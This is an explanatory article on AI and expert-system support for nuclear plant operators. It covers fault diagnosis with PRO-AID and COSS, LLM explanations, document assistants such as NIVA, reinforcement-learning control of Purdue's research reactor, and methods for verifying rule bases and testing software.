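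A reader can also find an apparent inconsistency by comparing two rows of the table. A failed steam pressure sensor upsets two balances if it belongs to the first heater and three if it belongs to the second, although the heaters have the same design and matching sensors. Nguyen and colleagues don't explain the difference. If the second row should mirror the first, only five faults have unique patterns.

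The method is also better suited to gradual faults than to accidents. Nguyen and colleagues drop the terms for change over time from their equations, so the balances hold only while conditions change slowly. In a large loss of coolant, the amount of water in each component would change quickly and some of the water would boil. The balances could then fail even where equipment and instruments were working properly.

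### Three crews in Idaho

Idaho National Laboratory built the Computerized Operator Support System (COSS) to present PRO-AID's findings to a crew. Ulrich, Lew and colleagues (2017), in *Operator-in-the-Loop Study for a Computerized Operator Support System (COSS)*, tested it mainly on the chemical and volume control system, which draws coolant out through the "letdown" line, cleans it, adjusts its boron and pumps it back. The chemical and volume control system also supplies water to the seals of the reactor coolant pumps.

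When PRO-AID finds a fault, COSS outlines the suspect components in yellow-green on a diagram and describes the problem. An expert system then selects a procedure, using rules that people wrote rather than the physical laws behind the diagnosis. The procedure appears on the screen with live plant readings. The operators decide whether to accept the diagnosis and the procedure. Earlier versions could also operate equipment, but the researchers left this out of the studies because they doubted that regulators would allow it.

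Three crews from one US plant took part, each with three licensed operators. They used a full-scale simulator set up to match their own control room.

| Study | Scenario | Role of PRO-AID |
|---|---|---|
| 2016, two crews | A failed temperature controller shuts off letdown | Not connected; developers ran it on simulator data beforehand and built the results into the display |
| 2017, one crew | Small leak in the letdown line | Found a fault within 18 seconds, but could not tell a leak from a blockage |
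| 2017, same crew | Leaking seal on a reactor coolant pump | Found the seal fault within seconds |
| 2017, same crew | Turbine faults, such as a wrong valve reading | Not used; researchers prepared the warnings |

The letdown leak did not set off the plant's alarms until 26 minutes after it began, and the seal leak was too small to set off any alarm. With COSS pointing to the seal, the operators confirmed that leak within two minutes. These times don't show how much faster a crew is with COSS, because a crew without it might have noticed the reduced letdown flow well before the alarms went off.

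The 2016 crews faced the fault on the existing control boards, on ordinary digital displays and with COSS. But Ulrich and colleagues thought performance measurements had limited value with so few operators, and relied on discussions after each scenario. In 2017 they also asked the operators to think aloud while using the turbine version.

The operators liked the early warnings and preferred graphs of recent trends to bare numbers. They wanted to see how PRO-AID had reached a diagnosis so that they could check it. They also asked to look ahead in the procedures, as operators had with COPMA-II. Most strongly disliked a grey scheme that reserved colour for important information, and wanted the usual red and green valve symbols back. Over successive versions, the designers added detail to the diagrams, spread the information over several screens and used more colour.

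The operators worried most that the highlighting could draw them to the wrong place. During the letdown leak, they thought COSS should have pointed to the reduced flow as well as the suspect components. They also feared that a wrong diagnosis would lead them away from the real fault. The narrower search at Halden gives this fear some support. Ulrich and colleagues replied that operators could dismiss a warning and could see the suspect component among its neighbours. But none of the scenarios they describe gave a crew a wrong diagnosis, so the studies did not test these safeguards.

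The turbine version added another risk. When it flagged a reading as wrong, it alerted the operator and replaced the number on the screen with an estimate, so a mistaken flag would hide a correct reading. Showing both numbers would avoid this.

No operating plant had installed COSS when Ulrich and colleagues wrote. Argonne National Laboratory now lists two kinds of nuclear plant application for PRO-AID: the operator studies, and equipment monitoring with data sets from two US utilities.

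### A language model explains the fault

Ulrich and colleagues pointed out that PRO-AID's output was not in a form operators could readily understand. Dave, Nguyen and Vilim (2024), in *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems*, connected the program to OpenAI's GPT-4, a large language model (a model trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text).

They tried the combination at Argonne's Mechanisms Engineering Test Loop (METL), which circulates liquid sodium. Staff added 10 °C to the output of TC 117, a temperature sensor at the outlet of a heat exchanger. About a minute later, five balances failed in a pattern that only a fault in TC 117 could explain. Another program gave GPT-4 a description of the equipment, the possible faults and PRO-AID's results.

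In this design PRO-AID decides and GPT-4 explains, although Dave and colleagues blur the division by also describing GPT-4 as deducing the fault through logical reasoning. Its answers named the right sensor but contained several weaknesses:

| Question | GPT-4's answer | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| What is the fault? | TC 117, with a list of the five failed balances | Two balances that use different sensors have the same name |
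| Why not another fault? | The others don't match the pattern for TC 117 | Nearly circular; the list of rejected faults also skips from F4 to F7, and F6 is the only one of the missing two that the answer accounts for |
| Is TC 119, a healthy sensor, working? | Yes | The answer also describes its readings as becoming "less consistent" |

The repeated name may have come from the data that GPT-4 received, and there may be no fault F5. Even so, a useful answer to the second question would have named, for each rejected fault, a balance that should have failed but didn't, or one that failed but shouldn't have.

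The answer about TC 119 is more worrying. GPT-4 interpreted the sensor's statistics by itself and reached the right conclusion, but some of the evidence it gave supported the opposite one. It could as easily have called TC 119 faulty and contradicted PRO-AID. Dave and colleagues controlled GPT-4's input but describe no check on its output.

Software could compare every fault and sensor named in the language model's answer with PRO-AID's own list and block any answer that does not match. This would catch a wrong sensor but not circular reasoning. A fixed sentence would be enough to report the diagnosis, such as "Sensor TC 117 has failed; balances 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6 do not hold." The language model is most useful for questions nobody anticipated, but its answers to them are the hardest to check automatically.

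Later systems divide the work differently. *Automating Cause-Effect Specification with Knowledge Graphs and Large Language Models* (2026) restricts the language model to stored facts about a fault, the equipment involved and the required action. A qualitative review of its explanations for a process plant found no invented equipment or faults. *Complex System Diagnostics Using a Knowledge Graph-Informed and Large Language Model-Enhanced Framework* (2025) sends some questions to diagnostic tools and lets the language model answer others from a description of the system, so a user would need to know which kind of answer they were reading.

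In *OperAItor* (2026), a system for chemical plants, the language model can make the diagnosis itself. It ranks faults from a catalogue, gives the evidence for and against each, and suggests checks for the operator. Restricting it to the catalogue prevents it from inventing faults, but faults missing from the catalogue remain a problem, as they are for neural networks.

Liang and Sin (2026), in *A Large Language Model Enhanced Fault Diagnosis Framework for Chemical Processes*, compared ten language models on 100 cases from a simulated chemical plant. Neural networks diagnosed the faults. The language models had to consult a group of networks whenever a single network was less than 95 per cent confident, then write a report. Some models followed this rule much less reliably than others, and larger models were not always better.

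In one case, the report ranked fault 15 first, at about 30 per cent, and fault 21 second, at 29 per cent. The true fault appeared only among the alternatives, but another language model, acting as judge, gave the report five out of five for quality. The report stated its uncertainty openly, which is useful, but a high score for a clear report is weak evidence that its first diagnosis is right.

*When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (2026) observes that studies of such combinations mainly evaluate the final diagnosis or report. To find out whether the language model's wording departs from the program's diagnosis, researchers would have to compare the two case by case, including cases where the program is wrong or undecided.

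### Errors in the map

Argonne promotes PRO-AID partly on the grounds that its only plant-specific input is the piping and instrumentation diagram, so no specialist has to build a detailed model. Someone still has to convert the diagram into the program's format, though Argonne now uses a model that can interpret images to draft the conversion. *Constructing Dynamic Master Logic Models as Knowledge Graphs for Complex System Diagnostics* (2026) similarly uses language models to build diagnostic models from engineering documents.

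A small error in the draft can produce a convincing false diagnosis. In the heat exchanger example, the map might leave out a bypass pipe that branches off after the inlet meter and carries 6 kg/s around both the tubes and the outlet meter. The inlet meter would correctly read 100 kg/s, while the outlet meter and the virtual sensor would both give 94. The program would report a possible fault in the inlet meter or a leak just after it, and its explanation would fit every reading. An engineer would have to compare the map with the actual pipes to find the mistake.

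Calibration can hide faults too. Before testing simulated sensor failures, Nguyen and colleagues reset the residuals to remove the effect of the two underperforming heaters. This was reasonable for the test, but a plant that recalibrated the same way would stop receiving warnings about those heaters.

Ulrich and colleagues also expected PRO-AID to need extensive testing on more systems and at more plants, because each has its own arrangement of sensors. They thought that choosing additional sensors would be fairly straightforward, but that working out a suitable response to every possible fault could be difficult. PRO-AID may locate a fault that nobody described in advance, but COSS can offer a procedure for it only if someone has already written one.

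## What plants use in 2026: document assistants and trials of automatic control

The language models that US nuclear plants began using in 2026 search documents and write answers from what they find. They do not diagnose a running plant the way PRO-AID and GPT-4 did together at Argonne. Software has also begun to adjust a reactor's power automatically, but only on a small research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana.

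### NIVA and its users

In August 2026 the Californian company Atomic Canyon launched the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA). According to *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026), the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which plant operators set standards and share experience, sponsored the project, and EPRI managed it. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, and the utility Constellation also contributed.

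World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) describes the two assistants that NIVA started with. The Knowledge Assistant answers plain-language questions from NRC guides, NEI guidance, INPO standards and EPRI reports. The Operating Experience Assistant searches records of earlier events and lets the user ask about the results. According to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026), NIVA also draws on private industry material, such as operating records and corrective procedures for equipment.

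A third NIVA assistant, for troubleshooting equipment, is expected to suggest what might have failed and guide staff through the problem step by step, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Austin's schedule from March put this module in the second quarter of 2026, but in August Atomic Canyon was still developing it and planned a pilot for later in the year.

NIVA grew out of Neutron Enterprise, which Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E) began installing at its Diablo Canyon plant in California in November 2024. The American Nuclear Society's *PG&E launches AI solution at Diablo Canyon* (2024) calls this the first on-site use of generative AI at a US nuclear plant. PG&E aimed to cut document searches from hours to seconds, according to Communications of the ACM. NIVA then went through a six-month pilot with users including Constellation, which operates 21 reactors at 12 plants.

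The best figure for adoption comes from IEEE Spectrum, quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). During 2026 nearly all 94 US reactors received an offer to bring AI into their operations, and most accepted. Nuclearn, a competitor of Atomic Canyon, claims more than 65 US partners, but these include NuScale, which is still developing its small reactors. Neither figure measures how many people at each plant use the tools or how often. *AI in nuclear operations* (Martin and Tylecote, 2026), a sponsored article, calls nuclear utilities' results with AI "mixed".

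IEEE Spectrum also reported that the Nuclearn and NIVA models "report to humans and don't go anywhere near power plant operations". Plants buy them partly because the industry's skilled workforce is shrinking. Contributors to the IAEA's 1988 meeting gave a similar reason for building expert systems. Developers of those systems had to interview specialists before they retired, whereas a document assistant can pass on only what the specialists wrote down.

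### How the software finds an answer

NIVA uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up relevant passages and a language model writes an answer from them. *AI-Assisted Knowledge Access for Legacy Enterprise Asset Management in Energy Operations* (Mercier, de Costa and colleagues, 2026) describes each step in a similar assistant at Ontario Power Generation, a Canadian utility with a seat on NIVA's oversight committee. This assistant helps staff use the software that manages engineering work, purchasing and spare parts.

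1. Before anyone asks a question, a program cuts the documents into passages and gives each one an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. When a question arrives, the system works out what the user wants and rewrites the question in the documents' vocabulary, for example by expanding acronyms.
3. It looks for passages that share words with the question and for passages whose embeddings are similar.
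4. It ranks the results and passes on as many as the language model's input has room for, dropping the lowest-ranked first.
5. The language model writes an answer and cites the passages.
6. An ordinary program turns the citations into links.

A common measure of similarity between two embeddings, *a* and *b*, is the cosine of the angle between them:

*similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (|a| |b|)*

*Evaluating ChatGPT on Nuclear Domain-Specific Data* (2024), which compared ChatGPT's direct answers with retrieval-based ones, has a test question that shows how this works. It asks how long "class III" power can be interrupted at a CANDU plant, and the correct answer is up to five minutes. Suppose that an embedding has only two numbers, one for how much a text concerns electrical supplies and one for how much it concerns time limits. Real embeddings have hundreds. If the question's embedding is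 (0.8, 0.6), four invented passages might score as follows:

| Passage | Embedding | Similarity to question |
|---|---|---|
| Current manual: class III power may be off for up to 5 minutes | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 |
| Superseded manual: class III power may be off for up to 10 minutes | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 |
| Standby generators supply class III power | (1, 0) | 0.80 |
| Crews may pause a drill for up to 5 minutes | (0, 1) | 0.60 |

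The program correctly ranks a passage about both subjects higher, but it can't distinguish the current manual from the old one because their text means almost the same thing. Someone has to remove the old manual from the collection or label it so that the program can exclude it.

Atomic Canyon's FERMI models produce the embeddings. The company trained them with Oak Ridge National Laboratory on more than 53 million pages of NRC documents. According to the laboratory, the company first tried commercial models, which struggled with nuclear jargon. Better embeddings make it more likely that NIVA finds the right passage, but a separate language model writes the answer and can still misrepresent that passage.

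### How accurate are the answers?

Atomic Canyon has published little evidence of its software's accuracy. Its *AI-powered innovation* claims that FERMI's searches are 40 per cent more accurate than existing products, but does not describe a test. Nuclear Engineering International says the work at Diablo Canyon proved that the software could handle nuclear jargon without dangerous errors, but gives no figures. Austin's presentation to an NRC symposium warned that every screenshot of NIVA showed "unverified output", which was sensible for a pilot, but it included no accuracy results either.

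Buyers also lack a common test. The American Nuclear Society's *Atomic Canyon partners with INL on AI benchmarks* reports a gap in standard benchmarks for nuclear AI products. Atomic Canyon and Idaho National Laboratory (INL) plan to fill it with a public set of tests. A company that helps write the test for its own product has a conflict of interest, but publishing the questions would at least let competitors and utilities check for bias.

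Mercier and colleagues do give measurements, though for a different assistant and an easier job. They compared staff's usual way of searching with the new assistant:

| Measure | Usual search | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant passages among the first five found | 56% | 72% |
| Answers that reviewers accepted as supported by their source | 62% | 80% |
| Median time for a task | 14.2 minutes | 8.3 minutes |
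| Tasks finished without an expert's help | 58% | 76% |
| Users' confidence, out of 5 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| Answers unusable or deliberately withheld | 14% | 7% |

The trial was small, with 30 questions for the search results and nine people for the timed tasks. Reviewers accepted 16 of 20 answers, which gives the 80 per cent figure. That result is consistent with a true rate from about 58 to 92 per cent, a wider range than the 70 to 90 that Mercier and colleagues give. By their calculation, the improvement from 12 accepted answers to 16 could easily be chance (p = 0.17). They present all of this as pilot evidence.

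The last row of the table combines unusable answers, which are failures, with withheld answers, which may be the right response when the documents don't contain an answer. In Texas A&M University (2026), the researcher Ndum complains that general-purpose models tend to produce made-up details about reactor safety margins, and would rather have a model indicate that it can't answer. An assistant that did this would score worse under the Ontario measure.

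Some of the remaining errors came from procedures that no longer matched how staff worked. Others came from vague questions, nearly identical screen codes, and words with several meanings, such as "hold". The assistant was designed to ask for more context or give several qualified answers in such cases.

### From an answer to a pump

A document assistant's answers can influence the people who operate a plant, even though it can't operate equipment itself. This can happen through three kinds of paperwork. Staff file a condition report when they find a problem, and someone decides how serious it is. An engineering evaluation records whether equipment is fit to stay in service. A work order gives maintenance staff their instructions. For example, if an assistant finds a past event that looks similar and turned out to be harmless, the person screening a condition report may give a serious fault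 a low priority.

*Nuclearn Deploys Gamma2 AI to Revolutionize Nuclear Plant Operations* (Oxford, 2025) reports that Nuclearn's language model solved a long-standing problem with an auxiliary feedwater pump in Texas. These pumps supply water to the steam generators when the main pumps stop, as happened at Three Mile Island. The account comes from coverage of the product's launch and needs independent support. If it is accurate, a language model has already influenced work on equipment that a plant depends on in an emergency, without being connected to it.

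Suppose a planner asks which oil a pump's bearings need, and the assistant finds a superseded manual that names a thinner oil. The planner copies this into a work order. Plants normally have several checks before the pump returns to service. A second person reviews the technical content, a supervisor approves the job, the mechanic may notice that the oil is unfamiliar, and staff test the pump afterwards. But the reviewer may open the cited manual, find the same oil there and approve the order. A half-hour test may also be too short for the bearings to overheat.

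The error is more serious if the planner uses the same answer for every pump of that type. A plant has spare pumps so it can tolerate losing one, but a shared mistake could disable them all. Woods and colleagues saw the same danger when an operator holds a single wrong belief.

A citation helps with some of the questions a reviewer should ask:

| Question | Where the reviewer can find the answer |
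|---|---|
| Does the document exist, and does it support the answer? | On the cited page |
| Did the answer leave out a condition or exception? | On the cited page and those around it |
| Is this the current version? | In the plant's register of controlled documents |
| Does it apply to this pump? | In the plant's equipment records |
| Does another document contradict it? | Only by a separate search |
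| Was the document right in the first place? | By calculation, testing or asking a specialist |

A reviewer can check whether a cited passage supports a language model's sentence, but can't tell from the citation how the model produced the sentence. The model may have written it from something it learned in training, then attached a passage that happens to agree or only seems to.

Links to sources can also increase users' trust in an assistant without leading them to check its answers. Mercier and colleagues designed the Ontario assistant so that people would verify an answer before acting, and they report that users trusted it more when links were consistently available. The assistant saved about six minutes per task. Spending six extra minutes reading the source would cancel that saving, so staff at a plant that buys such a tool to save time have a reason to skip the check. A link to the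 exact paragraph would make checking faster. RADIANT-LLM, Ndum's tool at Texas A&M, gives the document's name and the page number.

Critics have worried more about later uses of AI than about document search. Gizmodo's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence Is Being Used* reported that some lawmakers and AI experts wanted more safeguards because the Diablo Canyon tool could lead to other uses. Simay Akar, a senior member of the engineering society IEEE, told Communications of the ACM that nuclear power has no room for mistakes.

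### Adjusting a reactor from Idaho

In July 2026, Idaho National Laboratory (INL) announced a test on PUR-1, Purdue's low-power research reactor, in *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026). Computers in Idaho, the reactor in Indiana and a Microsoft cloud service in Virginia worked together to correct small fluctuations in power by moving an auxiliary rod. Nobody at the reactor moved a control rod by hand during the adjustments. INL calls the test a first, while Patel (2026), in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control*, limits the claim to the United States.

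The researchers began with what INL calls a digital control loop and then added a model trained by reinforcement learning. Theos, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin*, describe the equipment and three kinds of controller for it. The simplest is a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a standard industrial method that involves no learning. It calculates a movement *u* from the error *e*, the difference between the target power and the measured power:

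*u = K₁e + K₂ ∫e dt + K₃ de/dt*

The first term depends on the present error, the second on the accumulated error, and the third on how fast the error is changing. As an invented example, suppose the three settings are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, power is 2 per cent too low, the accumulated error is 10 and the error is shrinking by 0.5 per cent a second. The controller then moves the rod 1.0 + 1.0 − 0.1 = 1.9 millimetres, and an engineer can check each part of that sum.

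In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward after each one. Training adjusts its parameters to increase the total, with later rewards usually counting for less:

*total = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …*

Suppose the reward is minus the square of the error in power, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A gentle correction that leaves errors of 2, 1 and 0 scores −4.9. A faster one that overshoots, leaving errors of 2, 0 and −2, scores −7.2, so the program learns to make the gentle correction. A person still has to choose the reward. This one does not penalise changing power too quickly, so the program would learn to avoid fast changes only where they also increased the error.

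Theos and colleagues' third controller predicts the reactor's response over a short period and picks the best series of movements within limits on power, its rate of change, and reactivity, which determines whether the chain reaction grows or dies away. The prediction has to be fast because the cycle from measurement to command must take less than a second. In their tests, sending up to 2,000 encrypted signals took about 0.39 seconds on average. Their detailed simulations take 2 hours for the neutrons and 8.6 hours for heat and flow, so they use quicker approximations, including models fitted to many simulation results. These learned models could be inaccurate in conditions the simulations didn't cover, which could lead the controller to choose the wrong movements.

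The target for the whole system was better than 90 per cent accuracy, with forecasts ten seconds ahead. During steady operation, a program could usually meet this target by predicting that nothing will change, so forecasts made while power is changing would be a better test.

The main protection at PUR-1 is the way the equipment is connected. The reactor's control system sends measurements out through a data diode, which lets information travel in only one direction. Commands go to a separate test rig in the reactor pool, which has its own controller and an auxiliary rod. Moving this rod, which contains indium foil, slightly changes the chain reaction. A bad command from a software fault or an intruder can therefore move the auxiliary rod but not the reactor's three control rods. INL says the reactor's own safety controls always take precedence.

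This arrangement keeps the experiment safe even if the algorithm is poor, so the experiment's safety is weak evidence that the algorithm is good. INL's announcement doesn't include figures for how steadily either version held the power, so we can't tell whether reinforcement learning improved on the control loop. A commercial reactor would also need a controller with more influence than one small rod allows, so the controller's mistakes would have larger effects.

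Communication failures are another risk of remote control. Theos and colleagues' system fills gaps in the data with estimates from a model of the reactor until measurements return. Suppose the link fails while power is steady at 100, and someone at the reactor then moves a control rod, lowering power to 95. The estimate may stay at 100 until the link recovers, in which case a controller using it would not respond to the drop. The reactor's own safety system still has the real measurements.

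Chatzidakis (2026), who leads a related project at Purdue, describes a design that combines rules with learned models. One learned model identifies the reactor's state, such as start-up or constant power. Written rules limit which actions the program may consider, and another learned model forecasts the result of each. For the JOYO program, the developers had to supply the effects of each action themselves. A fuzzy logic system then scores the forecasts, and the program takes the highest-scoring action that would not break a safety limit. Chatzidakis warns that a shortage of data from abnormal conditions can limit the performance of the learned parts.

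*Nuclear Microreactor Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tunkle, Abdulraheem and colleagues, 2025) compares reinforcement learning with PID control on a simplified mathematical model of a very small reactor. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Augment Conventional PID Control* (Rigby, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) adds a learned controller to a PID controller, so engineers still have a familiar method to fall back on.

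### Plans for commercial reactors

Microsoft supplied the cloud service for the Purdue test, and INL, which the US Department of Energy owns, paid for the work from its own research programme. INL links the test to the department's Genesis Mission, which aims to use AI to speed up the design, licensing, construction and operation of nuclear plants while keeping people involved in decisions. Microsoft also has a project with the chip company Nvidia that is meant to cover a plant's whole life, including "continuous operations". These are still plans, and the result so far in reactor control is the adjustment of one auxiliary rod at a university.

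Purdue University suggests that a similar system might one day monitor and operate a fleet of small reactors remotely. Some officials have gone further. Under a headline about AI replacing people in power plants, 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms* reports on a talk by a Department of Energy scientist at an IAEA symposium in December 2025. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, objected to the aim of having people intervene in less than 5 per cent of normal operations. Khlaaf considered this unheard of in other safety-critical systems, which usually emphasise meaningful human control.

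Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, also expects people to keep making the operating decisions for a very long time because of regulation and risk, according to 凤凰网's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of the IEEE Spectrum report. In Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry*, a researcher named Primer ruled out using AI systems for safety-related functions. Primer's team was sharing its results with the NRC, and the US, British and Canadian regulators were working on joint guidance at the time.

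If software took over most routine control, operators would have less practice at running the plant when they had to take back control. Roth and O'Hara had a similar fear about operators' practice with paper procedures at Beznau. Halldale's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* reports that Nuclearn and the simulator company GSE Solutions are adding AI to operator training. Simulators could replace some of the lost practice if the exercises included automatic control failing or doing the wrong thing.

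## How rules and trained models are checked before a plant may use them

The Reactor Safety Assessment System (RSAS) was an expert system for the regulator's own use. Sebo, Bray and King (1988), in *Reactor Safety Assessment System*, explain that after a serious incident at a US plant, RSAS would analyse the plant's readings and report its conclusions to the NRC's Reactor Safety Team at the agency's operations centre. The Idaho laboratory that developed the response tree also developed RSAS. The system had several rule bases for different types of reactor, and a file for each plant with the values that trigger its alarms and automatic actions. According to Uhrig, only the file for Calvert Cliffs in Maryland was ready in 1989.

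The NRC guarded against over-reliance on RSAS by limiting the program's role. The person running it would be only one member of the team discussing the accident. A program used this way needs less proof than one that acts on the plant, because other people have a chance to catch its mistakes.

Suppose, for example, that RSAS misjudges one accident in 20, the team overlooks one in five of those misjudgements, and plant staff act on half of the bad advice that results. The program's mistakes lead to a wrong action in one accident in 200. A program that acted directly would have to make a tenth as many misjudgements to do equally little harm. If the team comes to trust RSAS and overlooks four misjudgements in five, the same software leads to a wrong action in one accident in 50.

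The limited role therefore needs testing too. *Expert systems and nuclear safety* (1990) recommends validating such programs with people using them and checking that those people stay in control. For any new system in a plant, Uhrig thought the ultimate question was whether its failure could lead to a situation in which the existing safety systems have to act.

### Testing the engine and the rules separately

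In 1990 the NRC and EPRI were starting a joint project on how to verify and validate expert systems. *Expert system verification and validation for nuclear power industry applications* describes the knowledge base as the main concern and as likely to need new methods. The project produced the eight-volume *Guidelines for the verification and validation of expert system software* (NUREG/CR-6316, 1995). Its researchers, at Science Applications International Corporation, assessed 153 conventional software testing methods against 52 types of defect. The methods worked well for every part of an expert system except the knowledge base.

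An inference engine is an ordinary program, so engineers can test it with a few artificial rules whose results they know in advance. If the rules are "if A then B" and "if B then C", and A is true, the engine must conclude C. If A later becomes false, it must withdraw both conclusions, provided the design calls for that. Several plants can use an engine that passes such tests, but each plant's rules need their own check. EPRI's verifiers had also checked the EOPTS engine separately from its rules.

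How much checking a system needs depends on how far development has got, which component is under test, and how strict the checking has to be. The system's complexity and required integrity determine which of three classes it falls into, with Class 1 the strictest. The user's manual in the *Guidelines* has 16 packages of methods for different combinations of stage, component and class, and it takes the consequences of failure into account. A program that guides a crew through an accident would need much more checking than a welding adviser, even if both had the same number of rules.

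### How a checker finds a conflict

Some faults in a knowledge base are visible without running it. Here are two invented rules for a pressurised water reactor:

```
RULE A   IF    pressuriser level is above 60 per cent
         THEN  reduce emergency cooling

RULE B   IF    coolant is less than 20 °C below its boiling point
         THEN  keep emergency cooling at full flow
```

Each rule makes sense by itself. Rule A prevents the pressuriser from filling completely, and rule B keeps water in the core. An engineer first has to tell the checking program that nobody can reduce the cooling and keep it at full flow at the same time. The checker then looks for pairs of rules with incompatible conclusions, and works out whether any plant state satisfies both:

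| Reading | Values that satisfy rule A | Values that satisfy rule B | Values that satisfy both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressuriser level | above 60% | any | above 60% |
| Margin below boiling point | any | under 20 °C | under 20 °C |

Both entries in the last column contain possible values, so the rules conflict. The checker can report an example, such as a level of 80 per cent and a margin of 5 °C. The crew at Three Mile Island faced a similar state and followed the equivalent of rule A.

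The engineer can resolve the conflict by adding "and coolant is at least 20 °C below its boiling point" to rule A. The margin cannot be both under 20 °C and at least 20 °C, so the checker can rule out a conflict between these two rules in every state without testing them one by one. The checker can also find gaps where neither rule applies, such as a level of 40 per cent with a margin of 30 °C. Someone then has to decide whether the program should give advice in that case.

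*Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System* points out that developers can run such checks before the program is ready for test cases. Besides conflicts and gaps, checkers look for these faults:

| Fault | Invented example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant rule | Rule C repeats rule B but also requires high containment pressure | C adds nothing now, but if someone lowers the limit in A and B to 15 °C and forgets C, C will conflict with A at 17 °C |
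| Circular rules | "If there is a leak, injection is needed" and "if injection is needed, there is a leak" | The engine may loop, or count a weak suspicion as evidence for itself |

Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh (1992), in *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems*, treat such anomalies as strong signs of an error, but an anomaly can also be harmless. For example, two rules may overlap only in a physically impossible state, and the checker then raises a false alarm unless an engineer has given it the relevant physical laws. If the inference engine stops at the first rule whose conditions hold, two conflicting rules never both fire, and their order in the file determines which advice the crew gets.

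A checker of this kind can't detect an error in a rule that is consistent with the others. If the 20 °C in both rules should have been 30 °C, it will report no problem. It would also find no conflict in a knowledge base that contained the original rule A but not rule B.

The NRC and EPRI project tested how much checking tools help people examine programs. The fourth volume of the *Guidelines* describes a three-day experiment with 20 participants from utilities, the NRC's training centre and other organisations. Ten examined a program for tracking emergency procedures at boiling water reactors, and ten examined a safety assessment program for pressurised water reactors. Half of each group used the best manual methods, and the other half also had results from real or simulated tools. Those with the tool results found significantly more defects of every type, raised fewer false alarms and finished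 sooner.

The most effective tool was a simulated one that used extra engineering information about the two systems. That result shows that such a tool would be useful if someone built it, and that a checker benefits from knowing about the plant as well as the rules. The experiment had only five people in each condition for each program, so it could not measure the size of the benefit precisely.

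### Choosing accidents to test

After these checks, engineers run the complete program through realistic accidents. Mirsky, Hayes and Miller, who wrote the sixth volume of the *Guidelines*, asked how many accidents the nuclear industry considered enough. They contacted 11 organisations, reviewed 29 documents and collected 39 examples, but found no standard for the number or type of test cases. Most examples had between 10 and 70 cases, though the range was from two to more than 3,800.

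Mirsky and colleagues ranked the sources of test cases for new software by how closely they resemble a real plant. Records from operating plants come first, followed by experiments at test facilities, textbook problems with known solutions, results from other accepted software, and the accidents that regulators require plants to analyse. For a modified program, the first step is to repeat tests that the old version passed.

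They applied this to the two programs from the experiment. System A, a generic version of EOPTS, got 16 test cases. Six were real events, including one at Browns Ferry Unit 3 in which some of the control rods failed to go in. System B was almost certainly RSAS, because it was in use at the NRC's operations centre, where it helped the reactor safety team follow the critical safety functions. It got 26 cases, including a burst steam generator tube at Ginna in 1982 and the loss of all feedwater at Davis-Besse in 1985.

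The method had suggested 12 to 20 cases for each program. Mirsky and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the larger number for System B arbitrarily, to illustrate three types of test case. An experienced nuclear engineer also had to pick the individual accidents, so testing a program meant to copy expert judgement still depended on an expert's judgement.

They were also less confident in their advice for Class 1 software, where failure has the worst consequences, than for the other classes. For Class 1 they recommended enough cases to explore anything that could lead to a catastrophic failure, but gave no figure.

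Another of their proposals was to generate cases from the rules. A program would trace a path from one rule to the next and describe each step in words, such as "the water level is unknown and pump A is off, so start pump B". A specialist would read the description and object to anything unreasonable. The program could also alter a condition to see whether the specialist noticed. This would have let people examine many more paths than they could run on a simulator, but in 1995 nobody had built or tried it.

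### Too many states, and too few tests

Testers have to choose which inputs to try because the number of possible combinations grows too fast to test them all. A program with 40 yes-or-no inputs has 2⁴⁰ possible states, about 1.1 trillion. At one state per second, testing them all would take almost 35,000 years. A modern computer that checked a million states per second would need only 13 days, but with 20 more inputs it would need more than 36,000 years. EOPTS had 380 inputs, many of them measurements with far more than two values.

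Besides computing time, each test needs a correct answer to compare with the program's, and no specialist could supply a trillion of them. The order of events also matters, because the right advice can depend on what the crew did ten minutes earlier.

Engineers can instead test a random sample of the situations that the program will meet, which are called demands. If the program fails on a proportion *p* of demands, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, testers need enough passes to make that chance 5 per cent or less:

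*(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05*

*n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p*

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

If the program fails once while being tested for a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000, the testers need about 47,400 tests in total. If the developers correct the fault, the program is new, so strictly the count starts again from zero.

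Even with a perfect score on randomly chosen accidents, the 26 cases for System B would have been slightly too few to support a failure rate below 1 in 10. Mirsky and colleagues chose difficult and important accidents instead, so the formula doesn't apply directly. Their tests were good for finding particular weaknesses but could not establish a failure rate.

Thirty thousand tests are feasible for software alone. At 15 minutes each, a simulator running day and night would finish in about ten months, and several computers could share the work. A crew doing eight runs a day would need more than ten years. Testing therefore cannot practically demonstrate failure rates this low for a program and its users together, which is what matters for decision support.

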